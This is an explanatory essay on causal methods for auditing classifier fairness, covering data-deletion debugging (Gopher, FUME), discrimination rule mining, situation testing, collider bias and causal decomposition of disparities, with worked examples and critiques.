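Gopher measures bias with a group fairness metric on test data, subtracting the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's. Pradhan and colleagues call a set of training records a "root cause" of the bias if deleting it and retraining makes the bias smaller without pushing it below zero. The set's causal responsibility is

R = (bias before − bias after) / bias before.

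Suppose a lender's classifier approves 50% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group, a bias of 0.20. If deleting one pattern's records lowers the bias to 0.08, then R = 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. A negative R means the deletion increased the bias.

Deleting all the data would also remove the bias, because the classifier could then only guess. Gopher therefore ranks patterns by R divided by support, which here means the share of training records that match the pattern. If the pattern above covers 5% of the records, it scores 0.6/0.05 = 12. Gopher also skips any pattern that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen.

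Gopher searches for patterns the way Apriori does, with conditions in place of items and a minimum support of 5% in the main experiments. But when it merges two patterns into a longer one, it keeps the longer pattern only if its R is higher than that of both originals. This rule keeps the results short and readable, but Gopher can miss a good pattern whose less specific versions fail the test. On the German credit dataset, allowing patterns of up to four conditions still left 13,625 candidates.

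### Estimating a deletion without retraining

Retraining once per candidate would take too long, so Gopher uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if a record were missing. Training settles on parameters where the pulls of all the records balance. Deleting one record removes its pull, and the parameters shift by approximately

(1/n) H⁻¹ g,

where n is the number of records, g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss (the direction and strength of its pull), and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Combining this shift with the gradient of the fairness metric gives the estimated change in bias.

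The simplest way to estimate the effect of deleting a group of records is to add up their separate influences. But each influence assumes that all the other records stay in the data. Suppose the model has one parameter, the average of n numbers, and someone deletes m numbers whose average is d below the overall average. The overall average rises by md/(n − m), but the summed influences give md/n. The estimate is 5% too low when 5% of the data is deleted, and 50% too low when half is deleted.

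Gopher instead uses a second-order formula that Basu, You and Feizi proposed in 2020. The formula divides by n − m, which makes it exact for the average, and corrects for the difference in curvature between the group's loss and the whole dataset's. Pradhan and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining on the German data, and the second-order estimates came closest. Influence functions were up to 10,000 times faster than retraining when at most a tenth of the records were deleted.

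The estimates were much worse for a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, greatly understating the real effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the 2020 formula refines only the estimated shift in the parameters and still assumes that the measure of interest changes linearly with that shift. Their estimator also accounts for curvature in the measure. Across six combinations of dataset and model, its rankings of groups were much closer to those from retraining than first-order influence rankings were. The estimator needs a smooth measure, however. Fairness metrics that count decisions change in jumps, so an analyst would have to use a substitute such as the average predicted probability.

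Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's total effect may be near zero because its members' effects are weak or because large ones cancel out. The standard estimate also tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' effects varied more.

### Deleting records and editing them

Gopher can also search for one change, such as a different age band, to make to every record that matches a pattern. It estimates each change's effect with a single step of gradient descent. The table gives results for four patterns under logistic regression, with statistical parity as the metric. The German results concern age and the Adult results concern gender.

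| Dataset | Pattern | Share of records | Bias removed by deletion | Bias removed by best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German | Men aged 45 or over who had repaid all credit on time | 6.3% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| Adult | Divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over | 9.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult | Women who had never married | 14.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |

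The first edit changes records of older women to describe younger men, and the third changes divorced and widowed people's marital status to married. These edits show which attributes the bias is sensitive to, but they can't be defended as corrections because they make the records false.

Pradhan and colleagues found that the German records mostly described older people labelled as low credit risks. Deleting these records lowers the share of older people labelled low-risk, which would narrow the gap even if every label were correct.

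### Household income in the Adult dataset

Pradhan and colleagues' best example of a cause comes from the Adult dataset. They report that its income field gives household income for married people, and that the dataset contains more married men than married women. A man with a modest salary and a well-paid wife could therefore appear as a high earner, and a classifier would learn to associate married men with high incomes. This explains why the records are misleading, which a responsibility score can't do, but the explanation came from earlier studies of the dataset. Both Adult patterns in the table cover unmarried people, whose records don't contain the household income error.

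The pattern that fits the explanation is "married". It covers about 47% of the records, and deleting them removes almost all the bias. Pradhan and colleagues write that it missed the top results because its score was too low. However, a pattern that removes all the bias by deleting 47% of the records should score 1/0.47, or 2.1, while the two Adult patterns in the table score 1.5 and 1.3. A likely reason "married" missed the top results is that Gopher ranks patterns by their estimated effects, which tend to be least accurate for large deletions.

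Deleting all married people from the training data would not confirm the explanation either. If few unmarried people have high incomes, a classifier trained only on unmarried people will predict a low income for nearly everyone. Men and women would then get similar predictions whether or not the deleted incomes were wrong. A better test would replace each married person's household income with their individual income, if available, and retrain the classifier.

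### Random forests and machine unlearning

Influence functions need a smooth loss function, which random forests don't have. *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) presents a similar system for these models, FairDebugger. Machine unlearning updates a model to behave as if it had been trained without certain records. FairDebugger uses a type of forest designed for this. The splits near the top of each tree are random, so deletions rarely affect them. Lower down, the program uses counts stored in the tree to check whether a deletion would change the best split, and retrains only the branches where it would.

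Surve and Pradhan tested this on 1,000 random subsets of the German data and 1,000 subsets defined by patterns. The unlearned forests were usually about as fair as retrained ones, though estimates for subsets covering 5–15% of the records could be off by up to 25%. Unlearning is exact in the sense that it produces any given forest with the same probability as retraining, so the discrepancies presumably come from random choices during training, which would also affect the ranking of patterns.

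These are the five top patterns for the age gap in the German data, by statistical parity:

| Pattern | Share of records | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn checking account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| Savings of 100 to 500 marks, skilled job | 7.1% | 95.6% |
| Instalment plan with a bank, no other debtors | 12.0% | 93.4% |
| No checking account, no known property | 5.3% | 91.2% |
| Renting, woman who is or has been married | 10.0% | 89.9% |

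A later version of the system, FUME, gave weaker results on a larger dataset. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) applied it to the incomes of 139,833 Californians, where deleting the people who matched the best pattern of similar size removed 27% of the gap between men and women. In a survey of medical care, deleting the 6% of people with a cancer diagnosis removed 71% of a racial gap. The 2025 paper calls the subsets "attributable" to unfairness, while the 2024 paper mostly called them "responsible" for it.

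### What a deletion shows about causes

A responsibility score confirmed by retraining supports the causal claim that, without these records, this learning algorithm would have produced a classifier with a smaller fairness gap on this test set. The term "root cause" goes further, suggesting that the records are faulty or that they explain where the unfairness came from.

Accurate records can meet Gopher's definition. In the earlier lender example, deleting 600 correctly recorded defaulters from the unprivileged group reduced the gap from 0.40 to 0.10, so those records have a responsibility of 0.75. FUME's comparison method has a similar effect on real data. It deletes everyone in the unprivileged group who has an unfavourable label, which raises that group's base rate to 100%. On the German data, this removed 85.5% of the gap without identifying any fault.

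Faulty records can also score zero. Suppose 100 applicants of one type all repaid, but two clerks each wrongly recorded a different 45 of them as defaulters. A classifier that follows the majority refuses everyone of this type. Deleting either clerk's 45 records leaves 45 of the remaining 55 marked as defaulters, so the refusals continue. They stop only if both sets are deleted, and a pattern whose conditions are joined by "and" may be unable to describe both clerks.

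Another difficulty is that the responsibilities of the five German patterns add up to 468%, so they can't be shares of the blame. For example, nobody can match both the first and the fourth patterns, because one requires an overdrawn checking account and the other requires having no checking account, yet deleting either group removes more than 90% of the gap.

These effects may not be stable. The percentages in the results imply 800 training records, which leaves 200 people for testing, about 82 of them in the younger group. The original gap was about 10 percentage points, so changing eight predictions could be enough to close it. Surve and Pradhan explain the first two patterns by the higher base rates of the older people in them (70% against 57% for younger people, and 70% against 62%). But the whole dataset has a similar difference, 74% against 64%. Deleting either subset would change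 that difference by about one point at most, which hardly explains why nearly the whole gap in predictions disappeared.

Searching many subsets makes lucky results more likely. FUME examined 2,299 subsets of the German data. Suppose none of the deletions had a systematic effect, but each shifted the gap by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, about three of them would still remove at least 90% of a gap of 0.10. FUME also uses the same test data to choose patterns and to measure their success. Measuring the chosen patterns again on people whose data wasn't used in the search, with several random seeds, would show how much of the improvement was luck.

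Random deletions of the same size would be a useful control. Surve and Pradhan already made 1,000 of them, but used them only to check the unlearning.

The results also depend on the fairness metric and the model. When Surve and Pradhan measured unfairness in the German data by equalised odds, which compares false positive and false negative rates between groups, five patterns each removed 100% of the gap. When they used predictive parity, the best pattern removed only 25%.

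A forest classifier was trained to predict whether officers frisked the person in records of 72,548 police stops in New York. Deleting all the women's records (6.5% of the total) removed the whole racial gap by all three metrics. For logistic regression on the same data, Gopher's top pattern covered 16.9% of the records and removed 25.6% of the gap. If deleting the women's records had worked as well for logistic regression, it would have scored about ten times higher than that pattern, so either the effect is specific to forests or Gopher's estimates missed it.

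Surve and Pradhan suggest that sex is closely related to race in these data, and that deleting the women stops the forest from relying on sex. If so, dropping the sex column should work too, and the women's records would not be the source of the problem.

### The case for debugging by deletion

The developers of these systems can reply that an engineer doesn't need a complete theory of causes to debug a model, just a change that works and some idea of where to look. Pradhan and colleagues recommend combining Gopher with error detection or with outside information about where the data came from, and the 2025 paper describes FUME's subsets as groups for a data scientist to inspect. Surve and Pradhan also found that deleting subsets of 5–15% reduced accuracy by only about 4% at most.

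Some evidence suggests that influence estimates can locate real faults. Pradhan and colleagues added records designed to make a classifier unfair, and a standard outlier detector found none of them. They grouped similar training records into clusters and ranked the clusters by influence. The top two contained almost 70% of the planted records. This is a better test than measuring a drop in bias, because the researchers knew which records were bad. However, it tested clusters rather than Gopher's patterns, and it doesn't show how often the method would flag harmless records in a dataset with no such attack.

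Other researchers have tried to repair biased models directly. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) describes a way to remove from a model the influence of the parts of a network of linked records that contribute most to bias. Aylapuram (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, reports that unlearning biased samples or features improved statistical parity between men and women by up to 97% in a smile-detection system.

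However, a repair can move the harm elsewhere. Haruna and Dauda (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, made image classifiers forget one group defined by age and gender, mainly by adjusting the text prompts that the classifiers compare with each image. The bias shifted to other groups, mostly along gender lines, so checking only the original gap would not reveal it.

The reply is weaker when a person wants to know whether biased records affected her own result. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) address this question with a program that changes a few training labels instead of deleting records, retrains the network and checks whether its prediction for that person changes. With 10,000 records there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to change ten labels, so the program first tries changing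 the labels that seem most influential. It judges influence with a simple linear model and by checking which training records activate the same neurons as the person's own record.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,100 cases from seven fairness datasets and found that changing a small number of labels could reverse predictions. A reversal shows that the prediction depended on those labels. Showing that the labels were wrong requires separate evidence, because a correct prediction can depend on correct labels in the same way.

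## From discriminatory rules to causal tests of discrimination

The second causal question about unfairness is whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group, for example whether a lender would have approved a loan applicant it refused. Since 2008, researchers have looked for discrimination by mining rules from records of decisions about people. These rules show that a group fares worse in some situation, but this can happen for many reasons, so researchers have since added matching and causal graphs to test whether discrimination is the cause.

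### Rules about a group in a context

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, introduced the discriminatory rule. Its antecedent has two parts: A, which is membership of a protected group, and B, the context, which can be any other facts about a person. The consequent C is usually an unfavourable decision. The extended lift of the rule is

confidence(A and B → C) / confidence(B → C),

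which is the ordinary lift of A → C among the people who match B. The context matters because a lender might treat women fairly overall but rarely give car loans to older women.

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives the example of a lender that puts 25% of all applicants from New York City in the bad credit class, but 75% of black applicants from the city. The extended lift is the ratio of these two rates, 0.75/0.25 = 3. An analyst chooses a threshold and calls any rule whose extended lift reaches it discriminatory.

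The 25% includes the black applicants, so the extended lift understates the contrast between them and everyone else. If a tenth of the city's applicants are black, the rate for the others is 19%, and the black applicants' rate is 3.9 times as high. If a quarter are black, the rate for the others is 8%, and the black applicants' rate is nine times as high.

The result also depends on which decision appears in the consequent. Among applicants in the German credit data who had no checking account and wanted to buy a used car, 96.3% had good credit, compared with 84.6% of the women in this group who were or had been married. The extended lift for good credit is 0.88, which looks mild, but for bad credit it is 4.15 (15.4% divided by 3.7%), although only two of the 13 women had bad credit. Because the two lifts can differ this much, Ruggieri and colleagues recommend checking both versions of a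 rule.

Many of the strongest rules cover very few people. With a minimum support of 0.3%, the 1,000 German records produced 20 million rules that mention a protected trait. A rule from the same data has an extended lift of 9, but its context contains only 18 people, all with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. The only two with bad credit were also the only two over 52. If age were unrelated to credit, this match would occur by chance in one of every 153 such groups, which is not rare enough to mean much in a search through millions of rules.

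The same researchers soon added significance tests in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009). These tests account for chance but not confounding. Another of their papers, *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (2009), calls the output of such a search "(prima facie) evidence of discrimination", which leaves room for an innocent explanation.

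Rules can also reveal a disparity when the data don't record race. Suppose 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood are in the bad class, and census figures show that 80% of the people there are black. Even if all of the remaining 5% were black, about 94% of the neighbourhood's black applicants would be in the bad class (1 − 0.05/0.80). That is nearly four times the city's average. But within the neighbourhood, race may make no difference, or the other applicants may have an even higher rate. Whether race causes the refusals depends on why the lender avoids the neighbourhood and on how race affects where people live.

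### Searching for affected subgroups

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) presented *FairTest*, a tool that developers can use to check their own software. It looks for statistically significant associations between a protected attribute and the software's output within meaningful subgroups of users.

FairTest finds subgroups by growing a tree instead of listing every frequent combination of traits. It tries splitting the users by each available attribute, such as state or occupation, and keeps the split that gives the strongest average association in the resulting subgroups. It then repeats this within each subgroup. On the Adult dataset, FairTest found associations about as strong as those from a search through frequent itemsets, while examining an eighth to a quarter as many subgroups. It tests the chosen subgroups on separate records and corrects for the number of tests to guard against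 chance findings. In simulated data with planted disparities, it reported no false ones.

They also simulated a pricing scheme like one the *Wall Street Journal* had found at Staples, an office retailer. Online customers within 20 miles of a competitor's shop received a discount. Across the United States, 6% of both poorer and richer customers paid the higher price. But among white Californians, 8% of those with incomes below $50,000 paid it, compared with 4% of those with higher incomes. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4% and 1%.

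The simulated price depends only on location, so income could affect it only through where people can afford to live. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an experiment with invented customer profiles could therefore miss the disparity.

A developer can also name an explanatory attribute, such as a job applicant's qualifications. FairTest then adjusts for that attribute, but the developer has to decide which attributes count as explanations.

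### Comparing a person with similar people

Discriminatory rules are still in use. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a system that withholds some predictions and passes them to a person. It scores each rule by selective lift, which is the rule's confidence for people in a group minus its confidence for people outside it. If a classifier predicts a low income for 90% of black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with that degree, the selective lift is 0.50. The system keeps a rule if this difference is significant at the 0.01 level and most people outside the group receive the opposite prediction.

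A rule describes a whole subgroup, so the system uses situation testing to check each person the rule covers. This method began as a field experiment in which organisers sent pairs of testers to apply for the same job or flat. The testers in each pair matched in every relevant way except one, such as race. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted the idea to databases in 2011. For a given applicant, their program finds the k most similar people in the protected group and the k most similar people outside it, then compares how often each set received a favourable decision.

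The abstaining system uses k = 10 and a threshold of 0.3. If 8 of the 10 most similar white men have high incomes, compared with 3 of the 10 most similar people who are not white men, the score is 0.5 and the prediction fails the test. Because groups of ten are small, luck alone would push the score above 0.3 for about 6% of people if everyone had a 50% chance of a high income.

In an experiment on predicting incomes, the system, based on a random forest, could withhold a fifth of its predictions. The share of high earners it missed differed by at most 0.2 between groups, compared with 0.4 for a system that withheld only uncertain predictions. This is a useful improvement, but it doesn't show that race or sex caused the withheld predictions.

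The test also compares the classifier's prediction for one person with the recorded incomes of others. A high score may therefore reflect unequal pay in the data, even if the classifier never uses race.

### What "similar" has to mean

Two of the withheld predictions concerned black women in their thirties who worked in management. The classifier predicted a low income for both, although most of the similar white men had high incomes. But the first woman worked part-time, and many of the men she was compared with worked longer hours and had more education. The men compared with the second woman had the same education and hours as she did. The paper suggests that a reviewer might reasonably keep the first prediction and overturn the second.

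Even the nearest people in a database may therefore not be similar enough to compare. A good distance measure should also give more weight to attributes that affect the decision. Zhang, Wu and Wu, in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, choose matches using a causal graph and the estimated effect of each attribute on the decision.

Which traits to match people on depends on the effect being measured. One such effect is the direct effect of group membership, which is how the decision would change if only the person's group changed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, prove that comparing people who share all the other direct causes of the decision gives this effect. Also matching on indirect causes does no harm, but matching on consequences of the decision can. The proof assumes that the auditor knows every direct cause. If a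 lender relied on an interview that nobody recorded, the comparison could be wrong even if all the recorded traits matched.

Matching on everything gives a misleading answer if the question is about the total effect, because some of the matched traits may be mediators. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate this with a university that grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It refuses tenure to Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers, which suggests equal treatment. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood takes more working time from mothers than from fathers. If she would otherwise have published 18 papers, the better comparison may be Vincent, who has 18 and received tenure.

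Álvarez and Ruggieri call Mike an "all else equal" comparator and Vincent an adjusted one, and they don't claim that either is always right. They partly agree with Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that comparing people who differ only in skin colour ignores how race affects the rest of their lives. But Kohler-Hausmann distrusts attempts to measure a causal effect of race, whereas Álvarez and Ruggieri think the remedy is better causal models.

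The same researchers turned the adjusted comparison into an algorithm, described by Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. In their example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The program needs equations for how gender affects salary and balance. It works in three steps:

1. It calculates the part of her salary and balance that the equations don't explain.
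2. It changes her gender to male in the equations.
3. It recalculates her salary and balance, keeping the unexplained part the same.

The result is an imaginary man with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The program then compares decisions for women like her with decisions for men like him.

This method detected more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing, but that isn't evidence of greater accuracy, because the equations make the male comparators richer and a bank will usually approve richer applicants more often. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth for the equations. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption they call "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test. If the bank had recruited its male customers mainly through a pension scheme, for example, they would tend to be older, and the equations might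 attribute their higher salaries to gender when age was responsible.

### A causal network built from time order and probability

Bonchi and colleagues tried to learn the causal graph from the data instead. Their algorithm builds a network in five steps:

1. It turns each value of each attribute, such as "sex = female", into a yes-or-no variable.
2. The analyst puts the attributes in time order. For the Adult dataset, age, race, sex and native country come first, followed by education and family status, then occupation, then income.
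3. The algorithm draws an arrow from X to Y if X doesn't come later than Y and Y is more common with X than without it. These are roughly Suppes's conditions for a prima facie cause.
4. It removes arrows that add too little. The program looks for the set of arrows with the highest value of log-likelihood − (ln s / 2) × (number of parameters), where the log-likelihood measures how well the network fits the s records. This formula is the Bayesian information criterion.
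5. It gives each remaining arrow a weight of P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X).

To score discrimination against a group, the program takes many random walks through the network. Each walk starts at the group and follows arrows, choosing heavier ones more often, until it reaches the favourable or the unfavourable decision. If an arrow of weight 0.3 leads to a low-paid job and one of weight 0.1 leads to a well-paid job, about three quarters of the walks that choose between them will take the first. The discrimination score is the share of walks that end at the unfavourable decision. The program can also count how many of those walks pass through a legitimate factor, such as education, and treat that share of the discrimination as explainable.

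In the Adult data, the score was 0.98 for women, 0.994 for black people and 0 for men. Bonchi and colleagues see these extreme values as a strength, but they don't measure the size of an effect. A group whose only arrow led to a low income would score 1 even if the arrow's weight were tiny. Black people scored almost 1, yet low incomes were recorded for 87.9% of them and 74.8% of everyone else.

### Whether sparsification removes confounding

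The fourth step can remove a false arrow if the table includes the confounder. In the earlier example of 100 datasets, label bias produced both complexity gaps and unfairness, and the gaps themselves had no effect on unfairness. If the table records label bias, an arrow from the gap to unfairness doesn't improve the fit, so the criterion removes it.

If nobody recorded label bias, the arrow raises the log-likelihood by 6.6, more than the penalty of 2.3, so the arrow stays. With 1,000 datasets in the same proportions, the improvement would be 66 and the penalty 3.5, so more data would strengthen the support for the false arrow. The weights in the fifth step are also raw differences in probability, so they can include confounding even when the arrows are right.

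Bonchi and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct network given unlimited data, but only under strong assumptions. The time order must be correct and complete, and an effect with several causes must occur only when all of them are present. Under the second assumption, someone could have a high income only if they had every trait that leads to one.

The criterion can also remove a real arrow when data are scarce. In the German credit data, 31% of the 968 foreign workers had bad credit, compared with 2 of the 32 other people (6%). Rule-based methods classify this as strong discrimination, while the network has no arrows to or from foreign-worker status. Bonchi and colleagues prefer the network's result because nearly everyone in the data is a foreign worker.

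By itself, an arrow from foreign worker to bad credit would raise the log-likelihood by 5.8, more than the penalty of 3.5. But if bad credit already had one other cause in the network, the new arrow would normally need two extra parameters, which would raise the penalty to 6.9. An arrow that improved the fit by 5.8 would then be dropped. The arrow may therefore be missing only because 32 people are too few.

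In the Adult data, the two approaches disagree in the other direction. Black people make up 9.6% of the records, so a rule miner with a minimum support of 10% finds no rules about them. The threshold causes this, not the use of associations, and mining each group separately avoids it.

### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known comparison concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university rejected 69.6% of the women in the dataset and 56.3% of the men. A rule-based method would flag this 13.3-point difference as a sign of discrimination, but the results by department look very different.

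| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All | 44% | 30% | 2,651 | 1,835 |

Half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 554 women would have got in, compared with the 557 who actually did.

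In the network of Bonchi and colleagues, every path from being a woman to rejection passes through departments C to F, so there is no direct arrow and the explainable share is 1. FairTest's result on half of the data is similar. The difference between men and women in the same department was not significant overall (p = 0.80), and the only department with a significant difference was A, which favoured women.

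The network could not have shown that advantage, because women had a lower admission rate overall and the third step therefore ruled out an arrow from being a woman to admission before the algorithm took departments into account. The proof that the network is correct doesn't apply here, because it requires every rejected person to have applied to all four departments that lead to rejection.

Tramèr and colleagues call the department a confounder, but if sex influences which department applicants choose, the department is a mediator, like education in the salary example. The comparison within departments suggests that they did not treat women worse than men, but it doesn't show why so few women applied to A and B, or whether the university had discouraged them.

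Even the conclusion about the departments requires an assumption, because the data don't include qualifications. Suppose a department admits 80% of strong applicants and 40% of the rest. Half of its male applicants are strong, so it admits 60% of the men. Women apply only if they are strong, so equal treatment would mean admitting 80% of them. If the department admitted 60% of them instead, its admission rates for men and women would be equal despite a penalty of 20 percentage points against women.

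### Matching on the wrong variable

In that example, the choice of department is a collider, because both sex and ability affect it. Comparing people within one department creates an association between being a woman and being a strong applicant, which hides the discrimination.

Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in audits of classifiers. Their example is a company that uses a classifier to set salaries from race, education and suburb. It handles six people with the same education:

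| Suburb | White people | Black people | Predicted salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | Above $50,000 |
| B | 1 | 2 | $50,000 or less |

The classifier predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white people and one third of the black people. It would still pass an audit that changed only the race in each record, because no prediction would change. Xu and colleagues attribute the disparity to collider bias, because in their causal graph both race and salary affect where a person lives.

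Matching on a collider can also create false evidence of discrimination. Suppose an employer pays high salaries to 50 of 100 white workers and 50 of 100 equally educated black workers. All the highly paid workers live in one suburb. So do 25 of the low-paid white workers, but landlords there turn away low-paid black workers. Within the suburb, all 50 black workers have high salaries, compared with 50 of the 75 white workers. An auditor who matched on suburb would wrongly conclude that the employer discriminates against white workers, although only the landlords discriminate.

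This reasoning applies to actual salaries, which can affect where people live. It doesn't apply in the same way to the classifier, which takes the suburb as an input, because its prediction can't affect a suburb already on record. The suburb is therefore a mediator between race and the prediction. Changing only the race in a record correctly shows that race has no direct effect on these predictions, but it misses the indirect effect through suburb.

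Xu and colleagues propose a corrected test that averages the classifier's predictions over all suburbs, weighting each suburb by its share of the whole population. The weights are the same for both races. In their example, half of the people live in each suburb, so the average is 0.5 for both races and the classifier passes again. Getting averages of two thirds and one third requires separate weights for white and black people. The auditor could instead treat suburb itself as a protected attribute, as Xu and colleagues suggest for classifiers that don't use race.

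The corrected test did better than the simple one in an experiment. The researchers gave each person in the Adult dataset an invented suburb, generated from their race and salary, and trained several classifiers. For a decision tree, the simple test found 56% of the cases of discrimination, and 80% of the cases it flagged were correct. For the corrected test, the figures were 72% and 99%. However, the researchers defined the true cases by racial differences in recorded salaries, so the experiment shows that the corrected test agrees better with unfairness in the data, which may differ from the effect of race on the classifier's predictions.

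To measure the indirect effect, an auditor has to let the suburb vary with race, as it does in the population, and decide whether the company should be held responsible for that difference. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu criticise earlier methods for mixing the influence of discrimination with every other correlated influence. They use a causal graph to measure the effect along each path separately.

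## Separating a classifier's disparity into causal pathways

Measuring the effect along each path takes two kinds of evidence, one much easier to get than the other. An auditor with access to a lender's classifier can change the sex recorded for an applicant, leave the rest of her file alone and see whether the prediction changes. But the auditor can't change the applicant's sex and see what happens to her income, so estimating the effect of sex on income takes causal assumptions about society.

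### Experiments on a classifier's inputs

A classifier computes its prediction from its inputs alone, so an auditor who controls all of them doesn't need a causal graph to measure an input's effect on it. In *Conscientious Classification*, d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta (2019) call establishing causality in this case "rather trivial". The auditor takes a representative set of applicants, real or invented, and runs each one through the classifier once with each value of the protected attribute. The average difference between the two predictions is the attribute's effect.

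Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 applicants and finds that changing the recorded group from unprivileged to privileged turns 80 refusals into approvals and 10 approvals into refusals. The average effect is 0.07, but the result depended on the recorded group for 90 people, and the auditor can list them.

The experiment measures only how the classifier responds to the attribute. If the classifier never receives the attribute, the effect is zero however large the disparity, as with the lender's classifier that used only income and bank branch. Changing one input at a time can also create impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and predictions for them have little bearing on real decisions.

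d'Alessandro and colleagues point out that the same comparison is much harder with records of past decisions, because few people may share every trait except group membership and some of the traits that mattered may be missing.

An outside auditor often has no access to the classifier either. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024), in *Peer-induced Fairness*, propose comparing each organisation with its peers, meaning similar members of the other group. They applied the method to British firms seeking finance and concluded that 41.51% of micro-firms faced discrimination compared with larger firms. As in situation testing, the result depends on the peers being alike in everything the lenders considered, including factors the data may omit, such as collateral.

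### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) splits a disparity into three parts. The direct part is the response to group membership itself. The indirect part passes through mediators, such as income, that group membership affects. The spurious part comes from confounders, such as age, which may differ between the groups even though group membership doesn't affect them. Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's, so a positive disparity favours the privileged group.

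Suppose a lender's loan officers approved 67% of privileged applicants and 32% of unprivileged ones, a disparity of 0.35. An applicant's chance of approval was 0.1, plus 0.1 for being privileged, 0.5 for having a high income and 0.2 for being over 40. Being privileged raised the chance of a high income from 0.3 to 0.7. Because of past migration, 60% of privileged applicants and 35% of unprivileged ones were over 40. For simplicity, age didn't affect income.

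The decomposition moves from one group's approval rate to the other's in three steps.

| People | Conditions | Approval rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged | As they are | 0.32 | |
| Unprivileged | Officers treat them as privileged, but their incomes stay the same | 0.42 | +0.10 (direct) |
| Unprivileged | Their incomes also become what they would have been | 0.62 | +0.20 (indirect) |
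| Privileged | As they are | 0.67 | +0.05 (spurious) |

Because the example is linear, the last two changes are products. Being privileged raises the chance of a high income by 0.4, and a high income raises the chance of approval by 0.5, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The difference in age gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

In the general formula, x₀ stands for the unprivileged group and x₁ for the privileged. Y(1) is the decision a person would receive as a member of the privileged group, and Y(0) the decision as a member of the unprivileged group. Y(1, W₀) is the decision if only the direct treatment changed and the mediators W kept the values they would have in the unprivileged group. Then

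- DE = P(Y(1, W₀) | x₀) − P(Y(0) | x₀) = 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10
- IE = P(Y(1, W₀) | x₀) − P(Y(1) | x₀) = 0.42 − 0.62 = −0.20
- SE = P(Y(1) | x₀) − P(Y(1) | x₁) = 0.62 − 0.67 = −0.05
- disparity = DE − IE − SE = 0.35.

The last two terms carry minus signs only because their definitions run in the opposite direction.

Rule mining measures only the total disparity of 0.35. If the groups are the same size, the rule "privileged → approved" has a confidence of 0.67 and a lift of 1.35, whether all of the disparity is direct or none of it is. But the direct part and the rest need different remedies. If the officers stopped considering group membership, the disparity would fall to 0.25, and it would stay at that level until incomes and ages changed or the officers stopped using them.

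Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point with two invented models of university admissions, each with a gap of 14 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. In one model, the university considers only the department, and more men apply to the science departments, which admit a larger share of applicants. In the other, the university considers only sex. A court that knew only the size of the gap couldn't tell which model was right. Recording the department would help a great deal in telling them apart, because women who apply to science have an 80% chance of admission in the first model and 10% in the second.

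### The assumptions behind the three parts

Nobody observes unprivileged people with the incomes they would have had as members of the other group. To calculate the two middle rows of the table from data, an analyst needs a causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim use a template, the standard fairness model, which sorts the variables into the protected attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and the outcome Y. It makes these assumptions:

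- X does not affect Z, though the two may have a common cause that nobody recorded.
- X and Z may affect W, and all three may affect Y, but none of these arrows runs backwards.
- Apart from the link between X and Z, no unrecorded variable affects two of the four groups of variables.

Under these assumptions, with signs chosen so that the parts add up to the disparity,

direct = Σ P(z, w | x₀) × [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)]

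indirect = Σ P(z | x₀) × P(y | x₁, z, w) × [P(w | x₁, z) − P(w | x₀, z)]

spurious = Σ P(y | x₁, z) × [P(z | x₁) − P(z | x₀)],

where the sums run over all values of the confounders and mediators. Every term is an ordinary proportion in the data. The data must also include people from both groups with each relevant combination of traits, as matching requires. The analyst doesn't have to know how the confounders affect one another, or how the mediators do, which makes the template much easier to draw than a full graph.

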